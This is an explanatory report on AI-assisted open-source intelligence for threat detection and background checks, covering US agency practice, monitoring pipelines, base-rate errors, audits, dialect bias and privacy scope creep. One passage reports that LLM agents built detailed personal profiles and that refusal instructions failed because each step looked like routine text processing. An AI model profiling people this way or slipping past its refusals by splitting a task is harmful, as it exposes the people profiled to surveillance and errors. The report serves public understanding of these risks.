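# AI-Assisted Open-Source Intelligence for Threat Detection and Background Checks: Methods, Privacy Law and Scope Creep

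## What is open-source intelligence, and who uses it to look for threats?

Open-source intelligence, or OSINT, is intelligence produced from information that anyone can lawfully see, request or buy. Newspapers, court records, company filings and unrestricted social media posts all count. "Source" means where information comes from, and "open" means that nobody had to tap a phone, recruit an informant or serve a warrant to get it. The term is unrelated to open-source software.

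Analysts use OSINT for many purposes, from following a foreign war to finding out who owns a company. The two that most directly affect ordinary people are threat detection and background checks. Threat detection means searching for signs that someone may commit violence or another serious crime. A background check means looking into a named person before deciding whether to grant them a job, security clearance, visa or similar benefit. Police forces, intelligence services, immigration agencies and employers now do much of this work with software that collects posts and records automatically, and increasingly with AI that sorts and summarizes them.

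### What counts as open

The official US definition of open-source intelligence (OSINT) appears in *The INT of First Resort* (2024), a strategy from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's 18 intelligence organizations. The strategy defines OSINT as intelligence derived "exclusively from publicly or commercially available information" that meets a specific intelligence need. Downloaded posts therefore become intelligence only when an analyst uses them to answer a question that somebody needed answered.

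*Use of Open Source Information by the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2025), a report from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, is the most detailed official account of the information that open-source intelligence draws on. The Board, a federal body, reviews counterterrorism programs for their effect on privacy. Its staff wrote the report, and the Board, which lacked a quorum, never voted on it.

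The FBI defines publicly available information as anything published or broadcast for the public, anything the public can get on request, online, by subscription or by purchase, and anything a casual observer could see or hear. It also includes what a person learns by visiting a place or attending a meeting or event that is open to the public. The definition therefore covers what an observer sees at a march through a city center as well as public posts about the march.

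Commercially available information is information that a user has to buy, lease or license, usually from a data broker, a company that gathers personal data from many places and sells access to it. In a report to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2022), an expert panel quoted government auditors who said such companies hold credit histories, insurance claims, criminal records, past jobs, incomes, ethnicities, purchases and interests. Some of this comes from public records and directories, and the rest from sources that few people think of as public, such as loyalty cards, warranty registrations and web browsing. One large broker, LexisNexis, advertised more than 84 billion records from over 10,000 sources.

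Official definitions differ on whether purchased data counts as publicly available information. The FBI treats it as one kind of publicly available information, and did not distinguish the two in its policies until December 2023. A Justice Department order of January 2025 separates them, and reserves "publicly available" for information that nobody sells, leases or licenses. Separating them is more useful, because they differ in what they reveal and in whether the person described knows the data exists. ODNI's panel illustrated this with a comparison to 1981, when the presidential order that still governs US intelligence took effect. Americans then understood that the phone book and the *New York Times* were public, but they could ask for an unlisted number, and most could stay out of the newspaper. Purchased data now describes nearly everyone, in detail that an agency could once have obtained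 only by targeting a particular person, if at all.

The border with private information depends mostly on who can get in. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board set out where the FBI draws it:

| Where the information sits | How the FBI treats it |
|---|---|
| A page that anyone can open | Public |
| A site that requires registration | Public, if the site accepts every applicant and puts no further limit on who may see the information |
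| A member-only social media site | Public, unless the user has restricted access to the information |
| A profile, chatroom or messaging group with privacy features switched on, or with entry by invitation only | Not public: employees need consent or legal process, such as a warrant |

Under these rules, whether a post is public depends on the account's settings, not on who the poster thought would read it. Even a post to a small hobby forum is public if the forum admits everyone who applies. Leaking private data does not make it open data. Intelligence guidance from 2011, which the advisory panel cited, gives the example of a hacker who posts instructions for breaking into a bank. Those instructions do not make the bank's records lawfully available.

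"Open" also describes the information, not necessarily the tool used to search it. For example, the FBI uses Clearview AI, a service that matches a face against photographs gathered from the web but is not available to the public.

### Three uses

An agency may watch a topic or a place for threats, investigate a named suspect, or check a named applicant's background. The same software can serve all three tasks, but each task has a different starting point and different risks of error.

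Agencies often use the term "situational awareness" for monitoring a topic or place without starting from a named person. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board gives a hypothetical example in which the FBI receives an anonymous tip that students have heard of someone talking online about attacking a school in an Oregon city. Analysts search social media for posts about the city that contain words such as "kill", "shoot" or "pipe bomb", using a list that FBI lawyers have already reviewed. They then read the results in context, discard false alarms, and send any posts that still look dangerous to the local field office.

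Investigating a suspect begins with a person, or with something that leads to one. In another of the Board's hypothetical cases, a tipster reports three men in a car photographing a church in Ohio and supplies the license plate. A database search on the plate gives the owner's name, date of birth and address, and further searches turn up the owner's social media accounts. In one version, the accounts contain Islamic State propaganda and a photograph of the owner holding an assault rifle, and the FBI opens an assessment, its lowest formal stage of inquiry. In the other, the owner belongs to local civic groups and a nearby religious organization, and the FBI records what it found and stops. The second outcome is one argument for open-source work, because the FBI could settle the matter using public posts, without an interview, a search or a stakeout. The Board's staff accordingly count open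 sources "among the least intrusive means of investigation".

Government agencies check applicants for security clearances and visas even when nobody suspects them of anything. ODNI's panel collected federal contract listings, including one from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency for social media reports on people seeking a security clearance. The State Department requires nearly all visa applicants to list their social media accounts on their application forms. The rule affects some 15 million people a year, according to Just Security's *Advances in AI Increase Risks of Government Social Media Monitoring*, a commentary critical of the practice.

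We can therefore learn little about one use from evidence about another. An investigator who finds a rifle and a propaganda video on a suspect's page already had a reason to look at that page. A system that scans a whole city collects posts from residents whom no one had a particular reason to check, and almost all of them will be harmless. False alarms also have different consequences. One from a search of a place may send police to a stranger's door, while one from a background check may make someone lose a job or a visa without learning why.

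### Who does the looking

In the United States, the director of the CIA manages OSINT for the intelligence agencies, but many offices buy and search the data. The contract listings in the panel's report to ODNI show the FBI dealing with ZeroFox for social media alerts, the Coast Guard with Babel Street for software that collects and translates open-source data, and the Navy with a firm whose database lists facilities and key people related to actors under US sanctions. The intelligence office of the Department of Homeland Security told the panel that it used CLEAR, a commercial records database, to decide which accounts and records belong to the same person, a task called entity resolution. The office said this reduced the risk of mistaking one person for another.

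The FBI stands out because it both investigates crimes inside the country and gathers intelligence to prevent them. Local police departments also monitor social media, often around demonstrations and other public events. Immigration and Customs Enforcement sought contractors in 2025 to analyze "behavioral and social media sentiment", and the State Department announced that it would use AI to examine the accounts of student-visa holders. Both examples come from *Stop the Chill* (2026) by Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group wants Congress to stop federally funded police from scoring the sentiment of whole populations, and it stresses that the targets do not all share the same politics. In 2021, for example, the US Postal Service tracked posts from right-leaning accounts about protests against 5G networks and lockdown rules.

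Outside government, school districts and universities have bought monitoring services to look for threats of violence or self-harm. Companies watch for threats to their staff and buildings and check the people they hire. *When Online Threats Become Real-World Risks* (Graff, 2026), a trade magazine article, argues that corporate security teams need OSINT and quicker ways to assess what they find because hostile talk online can become physical action within minutes.

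Contractors do much of this work, and their arrangements with the agency vary. FBI employees enter their own search terms into Babel Street, while ZeroFox runs searches using terms the FBI provides. A customer may not know exactly what it is searching. The FBI told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that it did not know which databases supply Accurint, a LexisNexis product it uses to look up people and businesses, because LexisNexis considers the list proprietary.

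The public knows even less, and it knows more about some agencies than others. In September 2026, ODNI published its first report on the commercial data that intelligence agencies acquire, with figures on sensitive data and some of the spending. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, points out that the report widened the transparency gap between intelligence agencies and federal law enforcement, and argues that Congress should require the same openness from law enforcement.

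It is hard to establish from official statements whether the FBI buys Americans' location data. The Board's staff wrote in November 2025 that the FBI does not buy continuous or real-time location data from phone, internet or electronic service providers. In March 2026 a senator asked the FBI's director to commit to not buying Americans' location data. The director declined, and said under oath that the bureau does "purchase commercially available information", as FedScoop (2026) reported. The Washington Times (2026) took this to mean that the FBI buys location data collected through online advertising, contrary to what the previous director told Congress in 2023. The staff's and the director's statements may be compatible, since an advertising data broker is not a phone company and not all location data is continuous, but the director's quoted answer does not specify what the FBI buys.

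### From shortwave radio to language models

Open-source intelligence began with monitoring foreign radio. In 1938 John Whitton, a Princeton scholar running a research center in Geneva, became concerned about broadcast propaganda after conversations with the American journalist Edward R. Murrow, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Foreign Broadcast Information Service*. By 1941 the US government had a service listening to foreign shortwave stations, and during the Second World War it supplied the State, War and Navy departments. The service passed to the CIA's forerunner in 1946 and became the basis of a new Open Source Center in 2005, according to the CIA. For most of that time the work was largely translating the foreign press and reading obscure reports. *The IC's New OSINT Strategy Gets the Basics Right*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a discipline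 that grew and declined over time, and an office that officials moved repeatedly between the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

Those early monitors listened to foreign broadcasters who wanted an audience. With social media, private people also began to publish their opinions, friendships and whereabouts, and many of them lived inside the monitoring country. Smartphones and online advertising then produced more personal data, which brokers sold in bulk. By January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency was paying for location data from smartphones around the world. It told Congress that it separated out the American data and had approved searches of that data five times in two and a half years.

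Language models have changed how much labor it takes to use this material. Earlier tools each did one job, such as copying web pages, picking out posts by keyword or recognizing names. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies and describes how a single model can now do many such tasks from instructions in ordinary language. An LLM agent, a large language model that searches, uses tools and takes several steps on its own, can go from the first query to a draft report. Testing has not kept up with these capabilities. More than twenty of the studies raise concerns about invented facts, but the review found only one OSINT system whose rate of invented facts had been measured. The rate was 4%, under favorable conditions that others could not reproduce.

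In their 2024 strategy, US intelligence leaders recommend generative AI for finding patterns and summarizing large amounts of text, but also warn about inaccuracies. ODNI (2024) separately concedes that data which looks harmless item by item can raise significant privacy concerns when there is a lot of it and better software to analyze it. Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, argues that the Pentagon's access to commercial language models gives it a surveillance tool it could use against Americans.

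### Scope creep

When each further search takes little effort, an agency has less reason to stop at the task it started with. Scope creep, which intelligence officials usually call "mission creep", is the spread of monitoring to purposes, people or data that its original justification did not cover. ODNI's panel warned that an agency weighs the privacy risk when it first collects the data, but a later use may carry a different risk that nobody has weighed.

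It takes three forms, and examples of each appear in the commentary from Just Security.

- **New purposes.** The agency turns an existing operation to a different end. The Department of Homeland Security's National Operations Center, which exists to keep officials informed about emergencies and threats, issued multiple bulletins on the racial justice protests of 2020.
- **New people.** The agency extends its attention to people outside the group that justified the monitoring. Police in Boston labeled posts about Muslim religious and cultural practices "extremist" with no evidence of violence or terrorism.
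- **New data.** The agency moves on to kinds of information that it did not set out to collect. Police in Memphis created a fake Facebook profile and used it to befriend Black Lives Matter activists, which took them past public posts and into what the activists shared with friends.

A single case of scope creep can take more than one form, and the Memphis operation arguably involved both new people and new data. An agency can widen a program lawfully and openly, and it may have good reason to. For example, a credible warning about one school may justify looking at posts about the next one. But an outsider needs to know a program's original justification to identify creep. Even then, creep is hard to identify if the stated purpose is as broad as "situational awareness", because hardly any post about a public event falls clearly outside it.

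## How does an automated system turn public posts into a threat alert?

An automated system collects far more posts than anyone could read, discards most of them, and passes the rest to a person. It may also try to identify who wrote a post and whom that person knows, and rank the results for an analyst. Few products do all of this, and the order varies. Each step works only on what the previous step passed on, so an early mistake usually carries through to the end.

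The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board describes the simplest form of this process in a hypothetical case where an anonymous tip reports a threat to a school in an Oregon city. The tip gives no name or account, so analysts have to search by keyword and location. A tool returns matching posts, and the analysts read them. Commercial products can add several automated steps between the search and the reading.

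### Collection

A vendor can copy posts from web pages, buy them from someone else, or request them through a platform's official interface, which lets software retrieve data directly. Several platforms now release very little through these interfaces. *Social-HUMINT* (Casoria and Romano, 2026) compared five platforms. Since 2014, Facebook has let an app see only those of a user's friends who have also authorized the app. LinkedIn's only self-service interface returns the logged-in user's profile, and TikTok reserves its research interface for vetted academics and some non-profits. X sells access in tiers, which can include live filtered streams and searches of its full archive.

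If no interface provides the needed data, software can copy the pages themselves, which is called scraping. Platforms resist by limiting how many pages a visitor can request and by setting tests that are hard for machines to pass. Facebook also randomizes labels in its page code and removes posts from the page as the user scrolls past them, so a scraper cannot reliably collect everything in one pass. Older scrapers depended on a fixed layout and broke when it changed. A language model can usually find the name, employer or post in the raw page, whatever the layout.

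ShadowDragon, a contractor for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), makes SocialNet, a product that lets an analyst look up a person and see their public data from many sites together. A leaked list of those sites in 404 Media's *The 200+ Sites an ICE Surveillance Contractor is Monitoring* includes Bluesky, OnlyFans and Meta's platforms.

ICE used another product, Giant Oak Search Technology (GOST), to screen visa applicants and monitor some visa holders. GOST searched material that public search engines could find, records from paid sources such as LexisNexis, and pages that the vendor had copied earlier because it expected them to drop out of search engines. This description comes from the *Privacy Threshold Analysis*, a 2019 form that the Department of Homeland Security used to decide whether the tool needed a full privacy impact assessment. ICE did not know all the paid sources.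 Because the vendor stored copies, an analyst may also see a page that its author has since corrected or deleted.

Some purchased data consists of phone locations rather than posts. Citizen Lab's *Uncovering Webloc* (2026) found that Webloc, a product of the surveillance company Penlink, monitors hundreds of millions of people through location data from phone apps and digital advertising. A user can look up which phones were in an area at a certain time and where else they have been, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026). The project cites press reports that ICE bought Webloc and a companion product, Tangles, for $2 million in September 2025. In the school case, Webloc might show which phones had been near the building, but most would belong to students, parents, teachers and neighbors.

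The larger problem in that case is that collection can miss the threat. The student may have made it in a private group chat, which an open-source search cannot reach, or in a post that disappeared within hours. Accounts on X and Instagram are public by default, but TikTok accounts for under-16s start out private. A search for a threat among schoolchildren therefore has the poorest coverage of some of the people most likely to have written it.

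### Filtering by word and place

FBI analysts choose search terms, such as "kill" and "shoot", to suit the threat. Lawyers review the list for legal objections, but their review does not establish whether the terms will find the right posts. A search tool such as Babel Street's Babel X then keeps posts that contain a listed term and appear to concern the city.

The system often has to guess which place a post concerns. Some posts carry a location tag or name a place, but many do neither. A search for Salem or Portland in Oregon will also return posts about the cities with those names in Massachusetts and Maine. Matching posts by keyword is also imprecise. "This exam is going to kill me" matches, and so does an invitation to shoot hoops after class. "Don't come in on Friday" contains no listed term, although it could be the most important post of the week. Adding terms will catch more such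 posts, but it will also leave more posts to read.

ICE's internal affairs office used GOST in much the same way, with its own staff in place of the school. The office chose the search terms: words that might imply violence toward ICE, the names of ICE leaders, and the names of employees it considered under threat. According to DHS, daily reports showed a screenshot of each matching post with the account name. Staff decided which threats were credible and sent those to investigators. Searching for officials' names will also find posts that merely criticize them.

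Zignal Labs filters posts on a much larger scale. In a marketing pamphlet quoted in Jacobin's *ICE Will Use AI to Surveil Social Media*, the company claims that its software analyzes more than eight billion posts a day and provides "curated detection feeds". ICE has licensed the software through a reseller under a five-year, $5.7 million contract. ICE's procurement forecast, reproduced by the contract database HigherGov, describes it more plainly as a cloud-based service for monitoring online media in real time and seeing who is talking about relevant topics. That description would equally suit a company watching its brand. The eight billion figure is the vendor's count of posts processed and doesn't show how many alerts are correct.

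### Classifying text and images

Keyword matching cannot distinguish a threat from a complaint about an exam. A classifier, a model that sorts items into categories such as "threat" and "not a threat", is meant to make that distinction. To train one, people label a large set of posts by hand, and software finds which words tend to go with each label. The classifier can then score posts that nobody has labeled.

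The result depends heavily on what the labelers counted as a threat. Chen, Beland and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media*, had three people label each of 30,000 posts from Reddit, the right-wing platform Parler and a forum for "incels" (involuntarily celibate men). A post was violent if it threatened or used force and was likely to cause harm, including psychological harm. "I am going to kill you" counted even if the writer lived too far away to ever reach the target. That rule makes sense for a platform deciding what to remove, but in the school case the FBI wants to know whether somebody will act, which a classifier trained on these labels has not learned to predict.

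People also found the labeling hard. A majority of coders called 243 posts violent, but coders had some disagreement about 676. They differed over jokes, hypotheticals, implied threats and how likely harm was. The team then trained a simple classifier based on word counts. It often missed euphemisms and coded language, historical allusions such as guillotines, and threats inside long, otherwise harmless posts. It also did worse on a platform absent from its training data.

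Large language models remove some of this work. *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts* (2025) describes a method using open models such as Gemma and Mistral, so developers don't have to design separate stages to measure features of the text and sort it. An analyst can also describe the threat in ordinary language and give the model the whole conversation. That should help with the exam and the basketball game. It helps less with a private joke or a song lyric that everyone at the school knows, because the model, like any outsider, lacks that background.

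Images need their own software. Reader Supported News' *ICE Is Building a Social Media Panopticon* reports that Zignal's pamphlet lists computer vision, recognition of text inside pictures, and support for more than 100 languages. Such tools could find a threat that a student had written across a photograph, which a keyword search would miss. Penlink's Tangles detects faces, tries to identify them, and analyzes the sentiment of a target's posts. Neither a face nor a mood is enough to establish a threat, because many students are angry at their school, and a photograph of a teenager with a rifle in rural Oregon may well come from a hunting trip.

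### Finding the person behind the account

If a post still looks serious, the FBI needs to identify the person behind the account. Entity resolution attempts this by comparing details such as usernames, photographs, employers and places. The simplest tools check whether a username exists on other sites, and Casoria and Romano warn that these can return many false positives. Even a correct result shows only that somebody on the other site uses the same username.

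A match is more reliable when the search starts with more information. ICE gave GOST 30 to 50 pieces of data on each person it searched for, which could include a date of birth, phone number, email address, college and Social Security number. Staff then checked whether the results were about the right person. They could also run face recognition, but only on images that GOST had returned for that person. The analysts in the school case have far less to work with, perhaps one username and a few posts, so matches are weakest in searches that start from a threat rather than a name.

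Language models can use vaguer clues, including small details scattered through someone's posts. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) showed that they can link pseudonymous accounts at scale, and better than earlier methods. A system that makes more links can also make more wrong ones. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026) describes how such an error spreads in a lower-stakes task, compiling dossiers on scholars. If the agent picks the wrong profile at the start, the error carries into every publication, grant and summary that follows. In the school case, a wrong link could send the police to the wrong student's home.

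### Mapping contacts

Once the software has identified a person, it can look for people connected to them. GOST drew a "social graph" of family and known associates. ICE's targets were foreigners, but DHS acknowledged that ICE might also collect information about associates who were US citizens or permanent residents.

DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Repository for Analytics in a Virtualized Environment* (2020) gives the best public account of how ICE trains software to find such connections. The platform, RAVEn, combines government records with commercial and publicly available data. For one tool, staff went through investigation reports by hand, marking people, businesses, vehicles, phone numbers and addresses, and noting which belonged together. They trained a model on most of the marked reports and tested it on the rest. ICE would not consider the model ready until it reliably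 found what the staff had marked.

This is a reasonable test of extraction, since it can show that the model correctly attaches a phone number to the name beside it in a report, but it can't show that the report was right or that the connection matters. General-purpose language models may do poorly even at extraction. Palmieri and colleagues discuss a test of seven chatbots on posts about cybersecurity. GPT-4 scored 0.94 out of 1 at deciding whether a post was relevant, on a measure that combines precision (the share of positive results that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases found). But all seven did about 25% worse than specialized models at picking out names and other specific items.

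A line on a contact map also gives little information about the relationship. A student who follows the suspect's account may be a friend, an intended victim, or the person who told the tipster.

### Ranking, alerts and summaries

If several hundred posts remain, somebody has to decide which to read first. A score might combine how threatening the wording seems, how clearly the post is linked to the city and how recent it is. When an ICE employee selected a GOST result as valuable, that choice also influenced how the software ranked results in later searches. This saves time if employees choose well, but if they keep selecting one kind of harmless post, GOST will keep ranking similar posts at the top and they will see fewer of the others.

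The system ranks material and issues an alert for anything above a cutoff. ICE staff could set thresholds in GOST and be notified of new material on a visa holder without repeating the search, and Tangles lets users add accounts to a watch list. Lowering the threshold catches more threats but produces more false alarms, and the software cannot determine which error is worse. An agency will probably accept many false alarms when looking for a possible school attack, but the same setting would be hard to defend for routine checks on people nobody suspects.

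Language models can then write the summary that an analyst sees first. Even a small change of meaning in that summary can be dangerous. If a worried student posts, "He said he's going to shoot up the school," a summary that attributes the threat to the student presents a witness as a suspect. Models may also invent details. The 4% rate that Palmieri and colleagues found for one system came from a private, curated dataset, and the same system failed to complete 11% of its tasks.

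### Human review

In the Board's example, the field office that receives a lead from the analysts reviews it again and may open an assessment, gather more information or close the matter. DHS likewise required ICE agents to verify leads from RAVEn before taking any concrete law enforcement action.

Human review is probably the strongest protection against a false alarm, since a person who opens the whole conversation will usually recognize that a post is about a basketball game. Review can't recover a post that the filter wrongly dropped, because the analyst never sees it. It can also fail when the summary is fluent and the queue is long. Reviewers also need to know how these tools go wrong, but in one study that Palmieri and colleagues cite, experienced cyber-threat analysts had a median familiarity with language models of two out of five.

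The FBI told the Board that it does not monitor and audit every query, because vendors would then have to store the searches permanently, which would reduce privacy. Supervisors instead review the case file, every 30 days for the kind of assessment that a school tip might lead to. The file records what investigators pursued and why, but it gives little indication of how many harmless posts the search returned, and anyone judging the search terms would need that information.

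### What LLM agents change

In the process described so far, an analyst moves the work from one step to the next. An LLM agent can do this itself, using each result to decide what to search for next. Given the suspicious post, an agent might look for the author's other accounts, read replies from friends, examine photographs and draft a report. Each of these actions involves a decision to examine someone's data that a person would have made in the older process.

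In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a loop can find. They gave their agent the names and affiliations of 30 consenting computer scientists and had people check every fact it returned.

| Who searched | Facts per person | Accuracy | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |
| Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
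| Agent with GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Agent with GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |

The Gemini version cost less than $3 per person. GPT-4o with ordinary web search and reasoning found only about nine facts, though it was as accurate as it was in the agent, so most of the gain came from repeated searching rather than from the model. The agent gathered far more facts than the experts, but unlike them, it made mistakes. At 93% accuracy, a profile of 96 facts contains about seven false ones, and the GPT-4.1 version averaged about 21 false facts. Such errors may not matter to someone browsing out of curiosity, but in a threat inquiry a single false fact could bring in the police.

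Computer scientists are easy subjects because they publish a lot about themselves. The team therefore ran a second test on 30 volunteers from varied backgrounds, who checked their own results. The GPT-4.1 agent found about 68 facts per person with 92% accuracy, but only 70% of its web addresses were correct. This makes human review harder, because an analyst needs a working link to a page about the right person to confirm a fact. The researchers also instructed the models to refuse privacy-related tasks, but this had almost no effect because each separate step looked like routine text processing.

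Casoria and Romano report even higher accuracy from a system that builds profiles from Facebook and LinkedIn pages. It scored 97.3% on a combined measure of precision and recall when extracting stated facts, and participants rated its inferences 4.73 out of 5. But there were only 14 participants, all cybersecurity professionals from the researchers' network. The inferences covered traits such as communication style, and people tend to agree with general descriptions of themselves.

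These experiments measured profiling, and none tested whether an agent can recognize a coming attack. They also used models from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. Results depend on how the test is designed, too. Palmieri and colleagues contrast two evaluations of cybersecurity work. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o scored 91%, while human experts averaged 72%. When other researchers had models follow an analyst's real workflow of sorting incoming material, searching further and writing a report, none did the harder parts well enough for analysts to accept.

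The tests also don't account for people who lie. Palmieri and colleagues found that researchers had evaluated agentic systems only on material they assumed to be genuine. In a separate experiment, ten professional threat hunters judged fake intelligence reports generated by GPT-2, a 2019 model, to be genuine about as often as real ones. A student trying to get a classmate into trouble could open an account in the classmate's name and post a threat. An agent investigating that account might correctly identify the classmate's real accounts, friends and address, even though someone else had posted the threat.

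## How well does monitoring detect real threats?

Very few people who post online are planning an attack, so even a very accurate classifier that searches everyone's posts will produce mostly false alarms. The proportion of false alarms depends on the base rate, the share of a population that has the property the system is looking for.

### Why most alerts are wrong

Suppose a system scans 10 million accounts, and 100 of them belong to people who intend violence. The system has a recall of 99%, so it flags 99 of the 100. It also has a false-positive rate of 1%, so it wrongly flags 99,999 of the 9,999,900 harmless accounts. An analyst working through the alerts would find about one real threat in every 1,011.

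The general formula, known as Bayes' rule, gives the classifier's precision:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Better recall would hardly help, because a classifier that caught all 100 threats would still be right only once in about 1,001 alerts. For half the alerts to be right, the number of false alarms would have to fall from 99,999 to 99, or one for every 101,000 harmless accounts. This roughly thousandfold improvement would be hard even to demonstrate. By a common statistical rule of thumb, a developer would have to run the classifier on about 300,000 harmless accounts without a false alarm to be 95% confident of having reached it.

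A second classifier could recheck the alerts from the first. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent, it would leave about 98 real threats and 1,000 false alarms, so one alert in 11 would be right. But two models trained on similar text will probably flag many of the same jokes as threats.

Monitoring helps much more when it starts from a specific tip. Suppose police get a credible tip that one of the 500 students at a school has made a threat, and they run the same classifier on the students' accounts.

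| Where the search starts | Accounts | Real threats expected | False alarms expected | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tip, whole population | 10,000,000 | 100 | 99,999 | 1 in 1,011 |
| A tip about one school that is certainly true | 500 | 1 | 5 | 1 in 6 |
| A tip about one school, of a kind that is true one time in ten | 500 | 0.1 | 5 | 1 in 51 |

Even with the unreliable tip, police have about five accounts to check instead of 100,000. Every row uses the same classifier, and only the base rate differs.

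For the same reason, a precision figure from a vendor's test may not hold in real use. Chen, Beland and colleagues labeled 30,000 posts, some of them from forums where violent talk is common, and 243 were violent. At that rate of violent posts, about 45% of this classifier's alerts would be right.

Broad screening can still be useful despite these numbers. The classifier in the example narrowed 10 million accounts to about 100,000 and missed only one real threat, which is a great help if reviewing the flagged accounts takes little time and harms no one. At five minutes per alert, however, the review would take one analyst more than four years of full-time work. It would avoid harm only if the false alarms went no further than the analyst.

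The inputs are also much harder to know in practice than in an example. A missed threat usually comes to light only if the person acts, so an agency cannot easily measure its recall. If police visit someone who then does nothing, it is hard to tell whether they prevented an attack or bothered a harmless person.

### What official reviews measured

The best-known US test of social media screening began after the attack in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. Twenty-five senators asked DHS to check the social media of visitors and immigrants for terrorist connections, and the department started several pilots. Its Office of Inspector General (OIG) reviewed them in 2016 and published the results in *DHS' Pilots for Social Media Screening Need Increased Rigor to Ensure Scalability* (2017).

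In the first pilot, US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the DHS agency that decides immigration applications, tested whether an automated search tool could find useful information about refugee applicants. It concluded that the applicants had little presence on the platforms the tool could reach. In a second pilot, from April 2016, applicants could volunteer their usernames, and USCIS searched both by hand and with a tool from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The accounts the tool found did not always belong to the right applicants, so officers had to check them. USCIS decided that the tool was not viable and that manual review identified accounts better. Immigration and Customs Enforcement began a third pilot, on visa applicants, in August 2016.

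The inspectors mainly criticized the agencies for not defining success. USCIS rejected the DARPA tool for its low "match confidence" without having decided what level would be good enough. Immigration and Customs Enforcement had chosen some measures but had no plan for using them to judge the program. DHS accepted the recommendation to set clear standards, and pointed out that when the work began, nobody in government or industry had been able to screen social media on a large scale.

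Internal documents that USCIS (2020) released under a freedom of information request also suggest loose design. Staff described the refugee pilot as an "open-ended exploration". For people who had entered on fiancé visas, they tried three methods: searching by hand, using one company's scores to pick cases for review, and using another company's software to filter posts by place and keyword. The agency blacked out the results.

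These pilots mostly tested whether a tool could find the right person's account, which has to happen before anyone can judge what the person wrote. One clue about the later step comes from a 2016 DHS briefing on the refugee programs, quoted in Just Security. According to the briefing, account information "did not yield clear, articulable links to national security concerns", even for applicants whom other checks had marked as potential threats. This suggests poor recall, though the other checks may have been wrong about some of those people. Intelligence officials later had similar doubts about collecting visa applicants' account names.

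A later audit examined human collectors at DHS's Office of Intelligence and Analysis (I&A), which searches public posts and sends warnings to other agencies and local police. I&A issued about 1,100 open-source reports a year from 2018 to 2021. DHS OIG's *The Office of Intelligence and Analysis Needs to Improve Its Open Source...* (2022) traced 694 of them. On average, more than two weeks passed between collecting the information and creating a report, and one report in ten took at least 30 days. Of 62 finished drafts waiting for a supervisor in August 2021, 27 were more than two months old. They included potential threats to critical infrastructure and government leaders, although the auditors could not tell how urgent these were. Supervisors sometimes had drafts deleted when they became outdated in the queue, and nobody recorded how many.

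Much of the delay was clerical. Staff copied data between systems by hand, and the auditors watched one report take over 90 minutes to send. Language models could probably do much of the copying and drafting. Deciding what to report was harder. Collectors told DHS OIG that they struggled to tell a real threat from hyperbole, and their reference guide did not explain how.

Their superiors also disagreed. One I&A division checked 348 reports from the summer of 2020 and found 23 that broke oversight rules or fell below the threshold for reporting. An I&A official then reviewed the 23 and concluded that only one fell below the threshold. Developers who wanted to train or test a classifier on this office's decisions would first have to choose whose judgment to treat as correct.

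The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has also told I&A to develop performance measures that match its goals, according to HSToday. The number of reports an office issues is easy to count but doesn't show how many were right.

### Sarcasm, slang, dialect and translation

Readers from outside a group often misjudge its jokes and slang, and people who label training data pass their mistakes on to the classifier. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that classifiers trained on widely used collections of labeled tweets were up to twice as likely to call tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Labelers who were told a tweet's probable dialect were significantly less likely to label it offensive, so part of the error came from labelers misreading the tweets.

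An error of that size would matter a great deal in threat detection, though offensive speech is not the same as a threat. Suppose one million of the 10 million accounts in the earlier example belong to speakers of a dialect for which the false-positive rate is 2% instead of 1%. About 20,000 of the 110,000 false alarms, or 18%, would then involve these speakers, who hold a tenth of the accounts and are no more dangerous than anyone else.

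Translation errors can make harmless posts look like threats. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker who had posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer with an Arabic caption meaning "good morning". Facebook's software had translated the caption into Hebrew as "attack them", and Haaretz reported that no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. Police released the man after a few hours. Just Security notes that Instagram later inserted the word "terrorist" into English versions of some users' profiles. The Arabic originals contained the word "Palestinian", a Palestinian flag and a common phrase meaning "praise be to God".

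Most of these failures occurred in older systems, which made little use of context. In *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts*, language models outperformed earlier methods on both balanced data and data where threats were scarce. Current models are several generations newer than those tested.

High scores in such tests don't resolve the base-rate problem. At one threat per 100,000 accounts, a realistic test set would need a million accounts to include ten threats, and someone would have to determine whether each account was a threat. Models that understand language better may also still treat people unequally. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) asked models up to GPT-4 to decide imaginary criminal trials in which the only evidence was something the defendant had said. The models convicted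 speakers of African American English about 69% of the time and speakers of standard English about 62%. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse. An agency could test its own system by running the same posts through it in two dialects and comparing the alerts.

### Online leads that worked

Some online leads appear to have prevented violence. In 2019 the FBI noticed Richard Holzer through Facebook accounts that promoted white supremacy and violence. An undercover employee contacted him online, and agents later arrested him as he prepared to bomb a synagogue in Pueblo, Colorado. Holzer pleaded guilty and was sentenced to more than 19 years. In November 2022 an analyst at the Community Security Initiative, which protects Jewish institutions in New York, noticed tweets about shooting up a synagogue and alerted the authorities. Police arrested two men at Penn Station and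 recovered a gun, a large-capacity magazine and a knife.

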